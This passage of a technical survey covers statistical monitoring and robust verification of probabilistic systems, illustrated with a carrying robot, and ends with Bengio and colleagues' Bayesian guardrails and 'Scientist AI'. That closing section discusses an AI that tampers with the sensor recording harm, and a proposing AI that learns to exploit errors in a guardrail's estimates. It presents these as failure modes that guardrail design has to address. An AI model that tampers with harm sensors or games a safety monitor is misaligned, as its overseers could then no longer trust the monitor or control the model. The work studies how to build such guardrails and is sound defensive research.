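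The paper's own design, a mixture of linear monitors, lets engineers choose the features. It runs 300 betting strategies side by side, each with randomly chosen weights on the features, and uses their average wealth. The money automatically concentrates in the winning strategies. In an idealised version with infinitely many strategies, the mixture's log-wealth provably falls behind that of the best fixed strategy by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so for very small alpha its delay is essentially no longer than the best strategy's.

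The comparison covered 925 cases from 23 environments, 18 from standard verification benchmarks and five windy grids. The benchmark cases simulated the original system and tested it against a distorted model, for example one with noise added to the probabilities or with the largest and smallest probabilities swapped. In the grids, the environment had wind and the model didn't. Some models used single probabilities and others used intervals of 5% or 10%. Each case had 300 runs of 10,000 steps. False alarms stayed below 5% whenever the model was correct or its intervals contained the true probabilities.

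The results for wrong models cover only the 210,221 runs in which an ideal test, given the true model, raised an alarm. The mixture missed 5.0% of these, the score-based bets 15.8%, and the transition-wise bets 21.5%. The mixture was faster than the score-based bets on 35.3% of the runs and slower on 11.6%, and most of the rest were ties. Transition-wise bets were competitive only on small models, in systems that keep returning to the same states, or when the real outcomes were close to equally likely.

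These shares make detection look easier than it is. Judging from the number of cases, even the ideal test appears to have missed the wrong model in about one run in ten. Most likely, the errors didn't show up within 10,000 steps because they were too small or lay in states the system rarely visits. On the windy grids, giving the mixture the coordinates nearly doubled the number of runs in which it detected the wrong model. That is a strong reason to ask the people who know the machine which errors they fear, and to build the features around their answer.

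### Scoring the model's predictions

Henzinger and colleagues' monitor measures how well a model predicts, reports a score, and leaves the decision to the user. Before each step, the model gives a probability for each outcome, and a scoring rule compares that prediction with what happened. The Brier score, for instance, is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, where the outcome that occurred counts as 1 and the rest as 0, so lower scores are better. The monitor then gives an interval for the model's average expected score so far. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, every interval it ever gives is correct. This guarantee needs almost no assumptions about the environment, which may change at every step.

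For the robot, the nominal model's score is 0.0002 on a clean step and 1.96 on a slip, so it averages 0.020 if p = 0.01 and 0.059 if p = 0.03. At the end of a full run with p = 0.03, the published formula gives an interval of 0.059 plus or minus about 0.065, which still includes 0.020. Excluding 0.020 would take about 2,200 steps, whereas the betting test needs 228. The betting test is faster because it targets one suspected fault, while the interval must bound the score from above and below at all times.

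The differential monitor compares two models on the same data, so an engineer could use it to check whether a bold model predicts better than a cautious one that is already trusted. Across eight benchmarks, Henzinger and colleagues found that it usually reached a decision within a few hundred observations and detected a badly distorted model after 29 to 78. When the noise in the probabilities was mild, however, 1,000 observations were not enough to tell the noisy model from the true one on three of the benchmarks.

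A weighted version of the test gives more weight to the errors that matter for safety. In one example model, the system never leaves a certain group of states once it enters, and an unsafe state lies outside the group. An unexpected move out of the group invalidates the safety proof, but one within it is harmless. Henzinger and colleagues give full weight to moves out of the group and a weight of 0.05 to all others. The weighted interval narrows more slowly, but in their simulation it revealed the dangerous error sooner.

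### Testing the safety certificate

Giacobbe and colleagues test the proof's central claim directly. A supermartingale certificate is a function that gives each state a number, such that the expected number falls, or rises by no more than some allowance, at every step. If this condition holds in every state, a property of the whole run follows.

A simple example for the robot assigns the value 0 to "zero slips", 0.0001 to "one slip", 0.01 to "two slips in a row" and 1 to "dropped". With p = 0.01, the expected value rises by 0.000001 per step from "zero slips" and doesn't rise from any other state, so it can rise to at most 0.001 over 1,000 steps. Since "dropped" has the value 1, the probability of harm is also at most 0.001, which matches the verifier's figure.

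To test a certificate, the monitor takes the observed change in the certificate's value, subtracts the allowance, and divides by the largest possible drop. If the certificate holds, the expected result is at most zero, so the monitor can bet on a positive result. For the robot, the result is 99 after a slip and −1 after a clean step, whatever the state. A stake of about 2% of the wealth then multiplies the wealth by 3 after a slip and by 0.98 after a clean step, so the certificate test is the same as the original bet on slips.

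In larger systems the two kinds of test can give different results, because a certificate test ignores the many possible model errors that don't affect the proof, as well as errors that make the system safer. If the engineers build the certificate with some slack, for example for p = 0.02, the guarantee on false alarms covers every p up to 0.02. However, a certificate is a sufficient condition for safety, not a necessary one, so the system may still be safe when the certificate fails and the proof no longer applies.

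Giacobbe and colleagues bound the probability that an alarm comes before the condition first fails. They also prove that if the average normalised score stays above some ε, and no score exceeds 1, an alarm follows with high probability within a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². A violation half as large can therefore take four times as much data to detect.

Violations often occur in only part of the state space. In their running example, a robot is 10 units from a target, and its certificate is the remaining distance. On flat ground it slips back a quarter of the time, and a slope between positions 3 and 7 makes slips more frequent. The condition fails only on the slope. They therefore compare stakes based on all past scores equally, on recent scores, and on scores from nearby states. The table shows how many of 50 runs raised an alarm at a false-alarm level of 0.05, with the median delay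 in brackets where at least half did.

| System and fault | Observations in violation | All scores | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Feedback controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
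| Feedback controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building, the condition fails in some regions but holds on average, so tests that pool all states never detect the failure. The controller with 5% weaker feedback violates its certificate at every step, yet no version of the test detected this in even half the runs. A monitor that has raised no alarm is therefore weak evidence that a proof still holds, unless someone has worked out how large a violation it could have detected in the time it has been running.

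### When only an early alarm counts

Kelly betting, which maximises the growth rate, minimises the delay for very small alpha but does not account for deadlines. Clerico and colleagues instead assign a value to an alarm at each possible time and look for the bets with the highest expected value. They prove that the best choice at each moment needs to depend only on the time and the current wealth.

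With a hard deadline, where an alarm has full value up to step T and none afterwards, the optimal test is close to the classical one that evaluates all T observations together. For normally distributed measurements, it never raises an alarm before step T. For yes-or-no data it can finish early, but its alarms come only when the deadline is near. For the robot, the test is roughly to raise the alarm at the 16th slip. At p = 0.03 this misses about 0.2% of runs, but the alarm comes around step 530 on average. A hard deadline is therefore the wrong goal for a safety monitor whose early alarms are worth more than its late ones.

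If the value of an alarm decays exponentially with time, the best constant bets become more aggressive. If it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 100 steps, Clerico and colleagues' formula implies that the robot's test should bet as if p were about 0.057, although the engineers expect 0.03. Two slips within the first 11 steps now set off the alarm. But the growth rate drops to 0.005, so a run without enough early slips takes much longer, and the average delay rises to about 600 steps. If the value decays on a time scale shorter than 1/g, which is 76 steps for the robot, the best constant bet loses money in the long run even though the model is wrong, and some runs never produce an alarm.

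Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026), in *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*, study tests with a strict deadline and bets that can vary. They find that it can help to bet more aggressively than Kelly when the test is behind schedule and less aggressively when it is ahead, and they train a neural network to choose the bets.

The carrying robot probably needs none of this. Its risk of dropping the load builds up evenly over the run, so the value of an alarm falls linearly over 1,000 steps, which is slow compared with 76 steps. Kelly betting is a reasonable choice on that scale. Clerico and colleagues' formulas also require a single, fully specified alternative, so the engineers would still have to choose in advance the slip rate they fear, here 3%.

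## Verifying against every model the data still allow

Before the carrying robot's betting test could start, the engineers had to specify the slip rate they feared. Robust verification starts from a class of possible models instead of such a guess, and the engineers use data to discard the models that fit badly.

### Choosing what may vary

The choice of class matters because data can only remove models from it. For the robot, the simplest class contains every model in which the grip slips independently at each step with some constant probability p. Since p is the only unknown, every logged step is evidence about it. Suppose the engineers have a log of 5,000 steps with 50 slips, no two in a row. If they accept a coverage error of delta = 0.001, they can conclude that p is below about 0.0152. The worst-case harm is then about 0.0034 per run, and normal carrying passes.

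A richer class of models has separate unknown slip probabilities after a clean step, after one slip, and after two slips in a row. It includes the clustered grip described earlier, which no single p can represent. But only 50 steps in the log follow a slip, and none follow two slips in a row, so the second probability could be as high as 0.15 and the third could be 1, which makes the worst-case harm about 0.9. If the engineers use one probability after a clean step and another after any slip, the worst case is about 0.26, and they would need tens of thousands of logged steps to get it below 0.01. The earlier figure of 0.0034 therefore depends at least as much on assuming independence as on the log, and the engineers need a physical reason to believe that slips are independent.

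The survey by Suilen and colleagues describes several common classes of model sets. Engineers can put an interval around each transition probability, or a single error margin around the whole distribution that follows each state and action. They can also list a few complete environments, such as one dry site and one wet one. With a list, nature, the imaginary adversary, must use the same environment in every state, but with intervals or margins it can choose the probabilities separately for each state and action. Sets that allow this separate choice are called rectangular. They are much easier to verify against, though they can make the worst case look worse than it would be in any real environment.

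### One test for every candidate model

The engineers can build the set with the betting test they already have. They run one test for each candidate value of p, all on the same log, and keep the values whose tests have not reached the threshold of 1/delta. Statisticians call this test inversion. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), a paper on survey methods, uses it to construct a confidence sequence, which is a set that is recomputed as data arrive and, with probability at least 1 − delta, contains the true value at every moment.

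The error probabilities of the many tests do not add up, because rejecting a candidate other than the real p isn't a mistake. The real p is one of the candidates, and the set leaves it out only if its own test rejects it. By Ville's inequality, that happens with probability at most delta.

The highest candidate p at which normal carrying meets the requirement is 0.0217. If the engineers expect the real rate to be 0.01, the bet against this candidate multiplies the wealth by 0.01/0.0217, or 0.46, after a slip, and by 0.99/0.9783, or about 1.012, after a clean step. If they are right, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.0040 per step on average, so at delta = 0.001 the test rejects 0.0217 after roughly 1,700 steps. It typically rejects higher values sooner. A robot with no data could therefore carry slowly for about 1,700 steps and then change to normal carrying.

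Both designs can therefore use the same evidence. With test-and-switch, engineers check whether the test has rejected their nominal model. With robust verification, they check whether the robot would be unsafe under any model the tests have not rejected. The difference matters most when there is little data and no test has rejected anything yet, because test-and-switch then lets the robot carry normally and robust verification doesn't.

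*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses bets for which the wealth is lowest for the candidate equal to the observed frequency and rises steadily on either side. The unrejected candidates therefore form an interval, and a computer can find each end by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, without running infinitely many tests.

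These bets also don't require a guess about the real rate. One version always bets on the slip frequency seen so far. Another averages over all possible rates and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. On the robot's log, the averaging version keeps every p between 0.0045 and 0.0188. It needs about 3,100 steps to reject 0.0217, compared with 1,700 for the test that assumes a real rate, because it has to estimate that rate from the log.

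### Looking at the log more than once

The limit of 0.0152 is the slip rate at which 50 or fewer slips in 5,000 steps would have a probability of 0.001, using the Poisson approximation. Like an ordinary significance test, this calculation is not valid under repeated checks, so the engineers have to fix the 5,000 steps in advance and calculate the limit once.

Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier work on Markov decision processes with unknown probabilities breaks this rule. Those methods sample the system, infer an interval for each transition probability, and solve the resulting model for its best and worst cases, repeating with more data until the answer is precise enough. Most use the whole error allowance in every round, which invalidates their proofs. However small the allowance, there are transition probabilities for which the usual single-sample interval, if updated forever,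 is certain to exclude the true value at some point.

One repair is to divide delta among the rounds. For example, round i can receive a share of 6/(π²i²), since these shares add up to 1. The tenth round then gets about 0.6% of delta. The shares must not shrink too quickly, because if engineers halve the share each round and space the rounds evenly, the confidence intervals never narrow to a point, however much data they collect.

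Confidence sequences avoid dividing delta among rounds, and after t observations the best of them have a width proportional to

√((log log t + log(1/delta)) / t).

The log log t term widens the interval so that it is valid at every moment. After a million observations the term is about 2.6, compared with 6.9 for log(1/delta) at delta = 0.001, so the extra width is modest.

### Four limits from the same log

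Other methods give very different limits for the robot. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of √(ln(2/delta)/(2N)) on both sides of the observed frequency after N observations. This margin doesn't depend on how common the event is, so it is far too wide for rare slips.

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses a method called linearly updating intervals. Engineers start with a prior interval from l to u for each probability and a strength n, the number of observations the interval is worth. After N more observations, in which the event occurred k times, the new interval runs from (n·l + k)/(n + N) to (n·u + k)/(n + N), and the strength rises to n + N. The computation is trivial, and if the environment doesn't change, both ends converge to the true probability.

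However, the interval may not contain the true probability along the way. Its width shrinks as 1/N, but the random error in the observed frequency shrinks only as 1/√N, so the interval eventually becomes narrower than the error. Suppose the robot's engineers begin with an interval from 0.001 to 0.1 and a strength of 100. Their log then gives an interval from 0.0098 to 0.0118. If they collected many such logs from a grip whose real p is 0.01, a little under half of the intervals would contain 0.01.

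*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) also uses the method. It acknowledges that the learned model isn't guaranteed to include the true one, but reports that the results remained sound in experiments. Kueffner and colleagues also list *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* among the works that reuse the whole error allowance. The method is reasonable for learning a good policy quickly, but it can't support a claim about coverage.

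| Method, applied to 5,000 steps with 50 slips | Upper limit on p | Worst-case harm per run | Coverage at delta = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly updating interval | 0.0118 | 0.0016 | no guarantee |
| Poisson limit | 0.0152 | 0.0034 | for one calculation |
| Averaging bets, by test inversion | 0.0188 | 0.0065 | at every moment |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.0376 | 0.050 | for one calculation |

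The engineers should probably use the third row if they plan to keep updating. Its limit is higher than the Poisson limit, partly because it also bounds p from below, which they don't need. With Hoeffding's inequality, the robot would need nearly 28,000 logged steps before it could carry normally.

### Finding the worst member

Once the engineers have an interval for every transition probability, they have an interval Markov decision process. It has the same states and actions as an ordinary Markov decision process, but its transition probabilities can take any values within their intervals that add up to 1 for each state and action.

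Suppose a delivery robot is about to drive down a ramp, where it will skid to the edge, drift or stay on course. The probability of eventual harm is 0.5 if it skids, 0.1 if it drifts and 0 if it stays on course. The engineers' best estimates of the probabilities of these three outcomes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so the nominal probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.07. The data allow probabilities from 0.05 to 0.2 for a skid, 0.1 to 0.4 for drifting and 0.5 to 0.8 for staying on course.

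To find the worst case, the computer first sets each outcome's probability to its lower limit. That uses 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.65 and leaves 0.35 to distribute. It starts with the most harmful outcome, the skid, and adds 0.15 to bring it to its upper limit of 0.2. The remaining 0.2 goes to drifting, which rises to 0.3, and staying on course remains at 0.5. The worst-case harm is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13. Setting both harmful outcomes to their upper limits would give 0.14, but that is impossible because the three probabilities would add up to at least 1.1.

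This can change the robot's choice. If a detour has a harm probability of 0.1 in every allowed model, the ramp looks better than the detour under the nominal model but worse under the robust one.

Robust value iteration repeats this calculation for every state, working backwards from the harm. Let V₀ be 1 for the harmful state and 0 for every other state. Each round then computes

Vₖ₊₁(s) = min over actions a of [ max over allowed probabilities P of Σ P(s′) · Vₖ(s′) ],

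where s′ runs over the possible next states, and the harmful state keeps the value 1. After k rounds, Vₖ(s) is the worst-case probability of harm within k steps of state s, for a robot that chooses its actions as safely as possible. To verify a given policy, the engineers use its actions and leave out the minimum.

For the carrying robot with p between 0.0045 and 0.0188, the worst case is always p = 0.0188. After one round, the value of "two slips in a row" is 0.0188. After two rounds, the value of "one slip" is 0.0188², or 0.00035, and after three, the value of "zero slips" is 0.0000066. After 1,000 rounds, the value of "zero slips" is 0.0065, which is within the 1% requirement. The model checkers PRISM and Storm include this procedure, as *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) notes, so engineers don't have to write it themselves.

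If a transition's probability interval includes zero, nature can remove that transition altogether. Suppose a robot keeps trying a stiff door until it opens. If each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.01 and 0.2, the robot is certain to get through eventually. If the interval is 0 to 0.2, nature can keep the door shut forever, so the worst-case probability of getting through is 0. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call a model stable if every transition is either impossible or has a lower limit above zero. For stable models, they can check complex requirements over unlimited time with the automata used for ordinary Markov decision processes. Unstable models require more restrictive automata that also work against an adversary.

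Data can't show that an event that has never happened is impossible. The usual solutions are to assume that the engineers know which transitions exist, or that every possible transition has at least a stated minimum probability. Either assumption becomes part of the safety argument. The carrying robot depends less on these assumptions because its requirement covers only 1,000 steps, in which an unseen event of tiny probability could add only a little harm.

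### Sampling until the answer is precise enough

When several probabilities are unknown, the engineers also have to divide delta among them. Kueffner and colleagues divide it among the state-action pairs and run a confidence sequence for each. The division has little effect. With a thousand pairs, each gets a thousandth of delta, which at delta = 0.001 only doubles log(1/delta). The need for separate data on each pair is a much greater burden.

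Their most efficient method bets against whole distributions over the next state instead of estimating individual transition probabilities, so it doesn't have to divide the allowance further among the possible next states. It keeps the distributions it hasn't rejected and searches them for the one with the worst expected value.

The experiments compared the new methods with older ones on standard benchmark models, covering 320 combinations of model and method, each run ten times. The task was to estimate, to within a given precision, the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal, using as few samples as possible. A method's score is the average ratio of the samples it needed to the samples the best method needed on the same model.

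| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Bets against whole distributions | 1.3 |
| Averaging bets on each transition | 1.5 |
| Best version of the three-step procedure, with delta divided among rounds | 5.9 |
| Sound method from 2019, reimplemented | 50 |

The abstract claims 50 times fewer samples than the 2019 method. Compared with the best three-step version, which Kueffner and colleagues built themselves, the new method needs between four and five times fewer. That is still a large reduction for a machine whose data are hard to collect. The models were moderate in size because each run was limited to two minutes.

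The algorithm is meant for a simulator or a system that engineers can reset. It chooses the actions that currently look best for reaching the goal and, according to the paper, explores unsafe states. A physical robot can't collect data this way. The carrying robot can collect its own evidence safely because the fallback produces slips at the same rate as normal carrying, which few real fallbacks would do.

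### Building a shield from a fixed log

Engineers who can't collect more data may have to work with an existing log. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) use such a log to build a shield, a filter that removes dangerous actions before a learning algorithm chooses among the rest. They assume that the engineers know which states are unsafe, which are goals, and which transitions exist.

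The method first calculates the frequency of each transition in the log and adds Hoeffding margins, dividing delta among all transitions. It then uses robust value iteration to find, for every state and action, the highest probability under any model within those margins of failing to reach the goal safely, if the system behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows an action only if this probability is below a threshold. With probability at least 1 − delta, every action it allows meets the threshold in the real environment.

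This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the risk of a whole run, because the shield does not account for the risk the system has already taken. Suppose a shortcut carries a worst-case risk of 0.5% each time, and the threshold is 1%. The shield would allow the shortcut every time, and a robot that took it 100 times could have a nearly 40% chance of causing harm. For a requirement like the carrying robot's 1% per run, the engineers would still have to verify the complete policy.

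Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield with two learning algorithms on four benchmarks, with between 26 and about 118,000 states. They ran each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average of all runs and of the worst ten. The shield helped most when the log was short. In the largest benchmark, a maze with two moving ghosts, the average of the worst ten runs with the shield was better than the average of all runs without it, at every log size. On a simulated frozen lake with holes, the shielded policies learned from short logs almost never fell in, but they also didn't reach the goal.

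These results measure the reward the policies earned, not how often they reached an unsafe state. The experiments also used a delta of 0.1, and in three of the four benchmarks the threshold was 0.2. A dangerous machine would need much smaller values, and so longer logs. If a model has a million transitions, a delta of 0.1 is split into 0.0000001 for each, and an action logged 100 times gets a margin of 0.29 on either side. In some states no action will then meet the threshold, so the shield allows the least dangerous action and any that are nearly as safe, and the guarantee no longer applies.

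In some benchmarks, the shielded version of the original policy got worse as the log grew. Longer logs narrow the intervals and lower the worst-case risks, so more actions pass a fixed threshold, including some fairly risky ones. With short logs, the wide intervals had acted as an extra safety margin. The threshold should therefore be the risk that the engineers are willing to accept, not a value that happens to work well with one size of log.

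### Machines with continuous motion

A drone's position and speed vary continuously, so engineers have to divide them into a finite number of regions before they can use an interval Markov decision process. In *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022), Badings, Romao and colleagues consider a drone that flies in random wind and whose mass is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms. They can sample the wind, but they have no basis for assigning probabilities to the possible masses.

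For each sample of the wind, the method computes all the places where the drone might end up, given every possible mass. Suppose that all these places lie inside a region in 60 of 100 samples, and only some of them do in 20 more. The sampled probability of reaching the region is then between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the mass. The method widens this interval to allow for the limited number of samples. Robust value iteration then yields a controller and a lower limit on its probability of success, which holds for every mass in the range with a confidence that the user chooses. The method requires that the drone's motion follow a linear model and that the wind's effect at each step be independent of its effect at other steps.

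Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, estimate the equations of motion from noisy data instead of assuming that the engineers know them. They use Gaussian process regression, which also bounds the error of its estimate at each point. The intervals on the probabilities of moving between regions then cover both the regression error and the error from dividing the space into regions. The engineers still have to assume that the unknown motion is a smooth function of a certain kind, since otherwise they could infer nothing from a finite log about the points between the measurements.

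The verifier sorts the possible starting states by whether the system certainly, possibly or never meets the requirement from them. A state is in the "possibly" group when the requirement holds for some models in the set but not for others. If p is between 0.0045 and 0.0188, the carrying robot's harm probability is between 0.0001 and 0.0065, so the robot certainly meets the requirement if the set contains the real p. With the interval from Hoeffding's inequality, the harm probability could be anything from 0 to 0.05, so the robot only possibly meets it. A "possibly" result calls for more data or smaller regions, while a "never" result calls for a different policy.

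### Updating after the environment changes

Engineers who keep updating the set also have to decide whether a rejected model may return. The set in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* depends on each test's current wealth, so a rejected model can return if later data fit it better. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) uses each test's highest wealth so far, so a rejected model never returns. If p never changes, both versions have the same coverage, and the second gives narrower intervals.

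If p does change, the version based on the highest wealth is dangerous. Suppose the grip gets wet right after the 5,000 logged steps, and p jumps from 0.01 to 0.03. In the version based on current wealth, 0.0217 returns to the set after about 800 more steps, and the robot has to use the fallback. In the version based on the highest wealth, 0.0217 never returns. The set contains only safe values of p until the tests reject those too, which takes about 12,000 steps, or 12 runs with a 2.6% probability of harm each. The set is then empty, so the engineers can at least tell that no model in their class fits the data.

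The coverage guarantee applies only when p is constant, so neither version has violated it. A betting test that started when the grip got wet would raise the alarm after about 520 steps at the same error level of 0.001. The long log made the robot's engineers justifiably confident about the dry grip, and that confidence delayed their response when the grip got wet.

If the limit were calculated from only the last 2,000 steps, the Poisson limit for a dry grip would typically be about 0.019, which allows normal carrying. Once the window contains 25 slips, the limit passes 0.0217 and the robot has to carry slowly. After the grip gets wet, reaching 25 slips takes about 250 steps. But a dry grip also produces 25 or more slips in about one window in six, so the robot would often carry slowly unnecessarily. With a window of 1,000 steps, the limit allows normal carrying only if the window contains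 8 slips or fewer, which happens in about one window in three for a dry grip.

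## Plausible hypotheses when the environment is not a small Markov model

The carrying robot has four states, and its sensors always show which one it is in. Nobody can write such a list of states for a machine that works among people or an AI system that advises them. Engineers can still check safety against every hypothesis that fits the data, as long as each hypothesis assigns probabilities to what the system will observe.

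### A committee of theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work out this more general version in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They call a hypothesis a theory, and a theory can be any rule that gives the probability of the next observation from everything observed so far. They want to build a guardrail that checks each action before it runs and blocks it if the risk of harm is too high.

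Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its predictions, the others may outvote that member, but the highest probability of harm that any member predicts is at least as high as the true one. Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues weight each by its posterior probability, which is proportional to the prior weight that engineers assign before seeing any data times the probability that the theory gave to the data.

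Suppose the carrying robot's engineers consider three theories: a dry grip with p = 0.01, a wet grip with p = 0.03, and the clustered grip described earlier, which slips with probability 0.3 after a slip. The probabilities of harm per run are 0.001, 0.026 and 0.47, and the theories' posterior weights are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The average probability of harm is then about 0.008, so normal carrying passes, although there is a 10% chance that the grip fails the requirement. Always using the most pessimistic theory would be useless, because a long enough list always contains one that predicts disaster. The engineers need a rule for deciding which theories remain plausible.

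### A bound that holds eventually

For independent, identically distributed observations, Bengio and colleagues multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory. They select the theory with the largest product and use that theory's probability of harm as their estimate. They prove that, after enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

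With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. The selected theory's posterior times its probability of harm is at least as large as the same product for the true theory. Since the selected theory's posterior is no larger, its probability of harm must be at least as high.

The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and the system can't detect when it has enough. Suppose the engineers consider only the dry and wet theories, with prior weights of 99% and 1%, and the grip is really wet. At the start, prior weight times probability of harm is 0.00099 for dry and 0.00026 for wet, so the rule selects the dry theory and gives a probability of 0.001 when the true one is 0.026. The odds of wet against dry are the prior odds times the wealth of the earlier betting test, which typically grows by 1.3% per step. The rule therefore takes about 100 steps to select the wet theory.

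### A bound that holds at a stated probability

When a machine's actions affect what it observes next, its observations are not independent. Here, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that one divided by the true theory's posterior probability can't grow on average, like a gambler's money in fair bets. Ville's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − delta, the true theory's posterior never falls below delta times its prior. For example, if the prior is 0.01 and delta is 0.001, there is at least a 99.9% chance that the posterior never falls below 0.00001.

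The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a certain fraction, the cutoff, of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If the cutoff is less than delta times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − delta the set of kept theories contains the true one at every moment. When it does, the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set assigns to an action is an upper bound on the true probability, for every action the system considers.

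For the robot's three theories, a cutoff of 0.2 keeps only the dry theory and gives 0.001. A cutoff of 0.05 also keeps the wet theory and gives 0.026, and a cutoff of 0.005 keeps all three and gives 0.47. The guarantee requires far smaller cutoffs. If the clustered theory had a prior weight of 0.05 and the engineers wanted a delta of 0.001, the cutoff would have to be below 0.00005. Since they don't know which theory is true, they have to base the cutoff on the smallest prior weight they want the guarantee to cover.

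The same inequality also supports a simpler rule of keeping every theory whose posterior is at least delta times its prior weight. This rule has the same coverage, and the engineers don't need to know the true theory's prior weight. It is another form of test inversion, because a theory's prior weight divided by its posterior is the wealth of a test that bets against it. At delta = 0.001, if the grip is dry and the prior favours the dry theory, the rule drops the wet theory after roughly 800 steps and the clustered one after roughly 2,000. But if the list is infinite, the rule may keep infinitely many theories, whereas Bengio and colleagues' set is always finite.

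### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Each of the ten arms had ten random yes-or-no features that the agent could see. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determined which features counted. An arm's average reward was the number of counted features it had, and each reward included random noise. The agent started by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely.

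If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was roughly the average reward of the best arm, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. Episodes also ended after 25 steps or when the guardrail blocked every arm. Each guardrail blocked an arm when its estimate of the explosion probability exceeded a limit C. The results come from 10,000 episodes.

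| Guardrail | Estimate it compares with C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True theory, for comparison only | Probability under the real hidden list | Almost no deaths at small C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Averaging | Posterior average over all lists | No deaths at small C, frequent deaths at larger C, and usually less reward than with the true theory |
| Largest product | Probability under the list with the largest posterior times harm | About as cautious as the plausible set with a low cutoff |
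| Plausible set, cutoff near 0 | Highest probability in the set | Blocked almost everything, so few deaths and little reward |
| Plausible set, middling cutoff | Highest probability in the set | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Plausible set, cutoff near 1 | Highest probability in the set | Rarely blocked anything, so frequent deaths |

Even the guardrail that used the true world model allowed many deaths at C = 0.1, because C limits only the risk of a single action, as does the threshold of the shields discussed earlier. If every action had a 0.1 probability of explosion, the probability of dying within 25 steps would be 0.93.

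Each list had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a cutoff above about 0.001 carries no guarantee in this experiment. Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the set's estimate was at least as high as the true probability. With large cutoffs, this happened far more often than the theory guarantees, but the average is misleading because the estimates were high enough mainly for the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, large cutoffs usually gave an estimate that was too low.

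The experiment doesn't show much advantage for the plausible set over averaging. However, its design favoured averaging, because the hidden lists were drawn uniformly, as the agent's prior assumed. The experiment did not test a prior that was only a guess.

### Representing harm and estimating the posterior

The bounds need a variable that represents harm itself, not just a record of it. For example, the variable might mean "the load hit someone" under one theory and "the sensor reported that the load hit someone" under another. The two theories make the same predictions until the sensor fails, so no earlier data can distinguish them. With a small enough cutoff, the plausible set very probably contains both until then. Bengio and colleagues suggest that if, under the theory about real harm, tampering with the sensor is also harmful, the system can avoid even the first instance of tampering.

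The bounds also assume that the system has the exact posterior. The bandit's agent could calculate it for 1,024 lists, but a system with a rich class of theories would probably use a neural network to estimate it. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for errors in that estimate and how to stop the AI that proposes actions from learning to exploit them.

LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, has since concentrated on the estimator. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that predicts without pursuing goals. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action causes harm, and reject the action if that probability is too high. It could also reject questions whose premise is almost impossible, because conditional probabilities become unreliable for such premises.

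Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal safety argument for this design. They want to train a predictor to approximate the posterior, using data that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The training must never reward the predictor for what happens in the world as a result of its answers. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

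P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The paper groups the possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were 100, the bound would be one in 10,000. The paper argues that both should be small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors and the training gives no signal towards them. It doesn't measure either quantity, and it sets out requirements for the system without building it.

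In this design, the guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with withholding it. The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. The guardrail uses the averaged posterior rather than the worst plausible theory, which gives 0.008 for the robot's three theories when averaged. A limit on the rise in log-odds also needs a limit on total risk, because a rise of 2.3 can take the probability of harm from 0.0001 to 0.001 or from 0.1 to 0.53.

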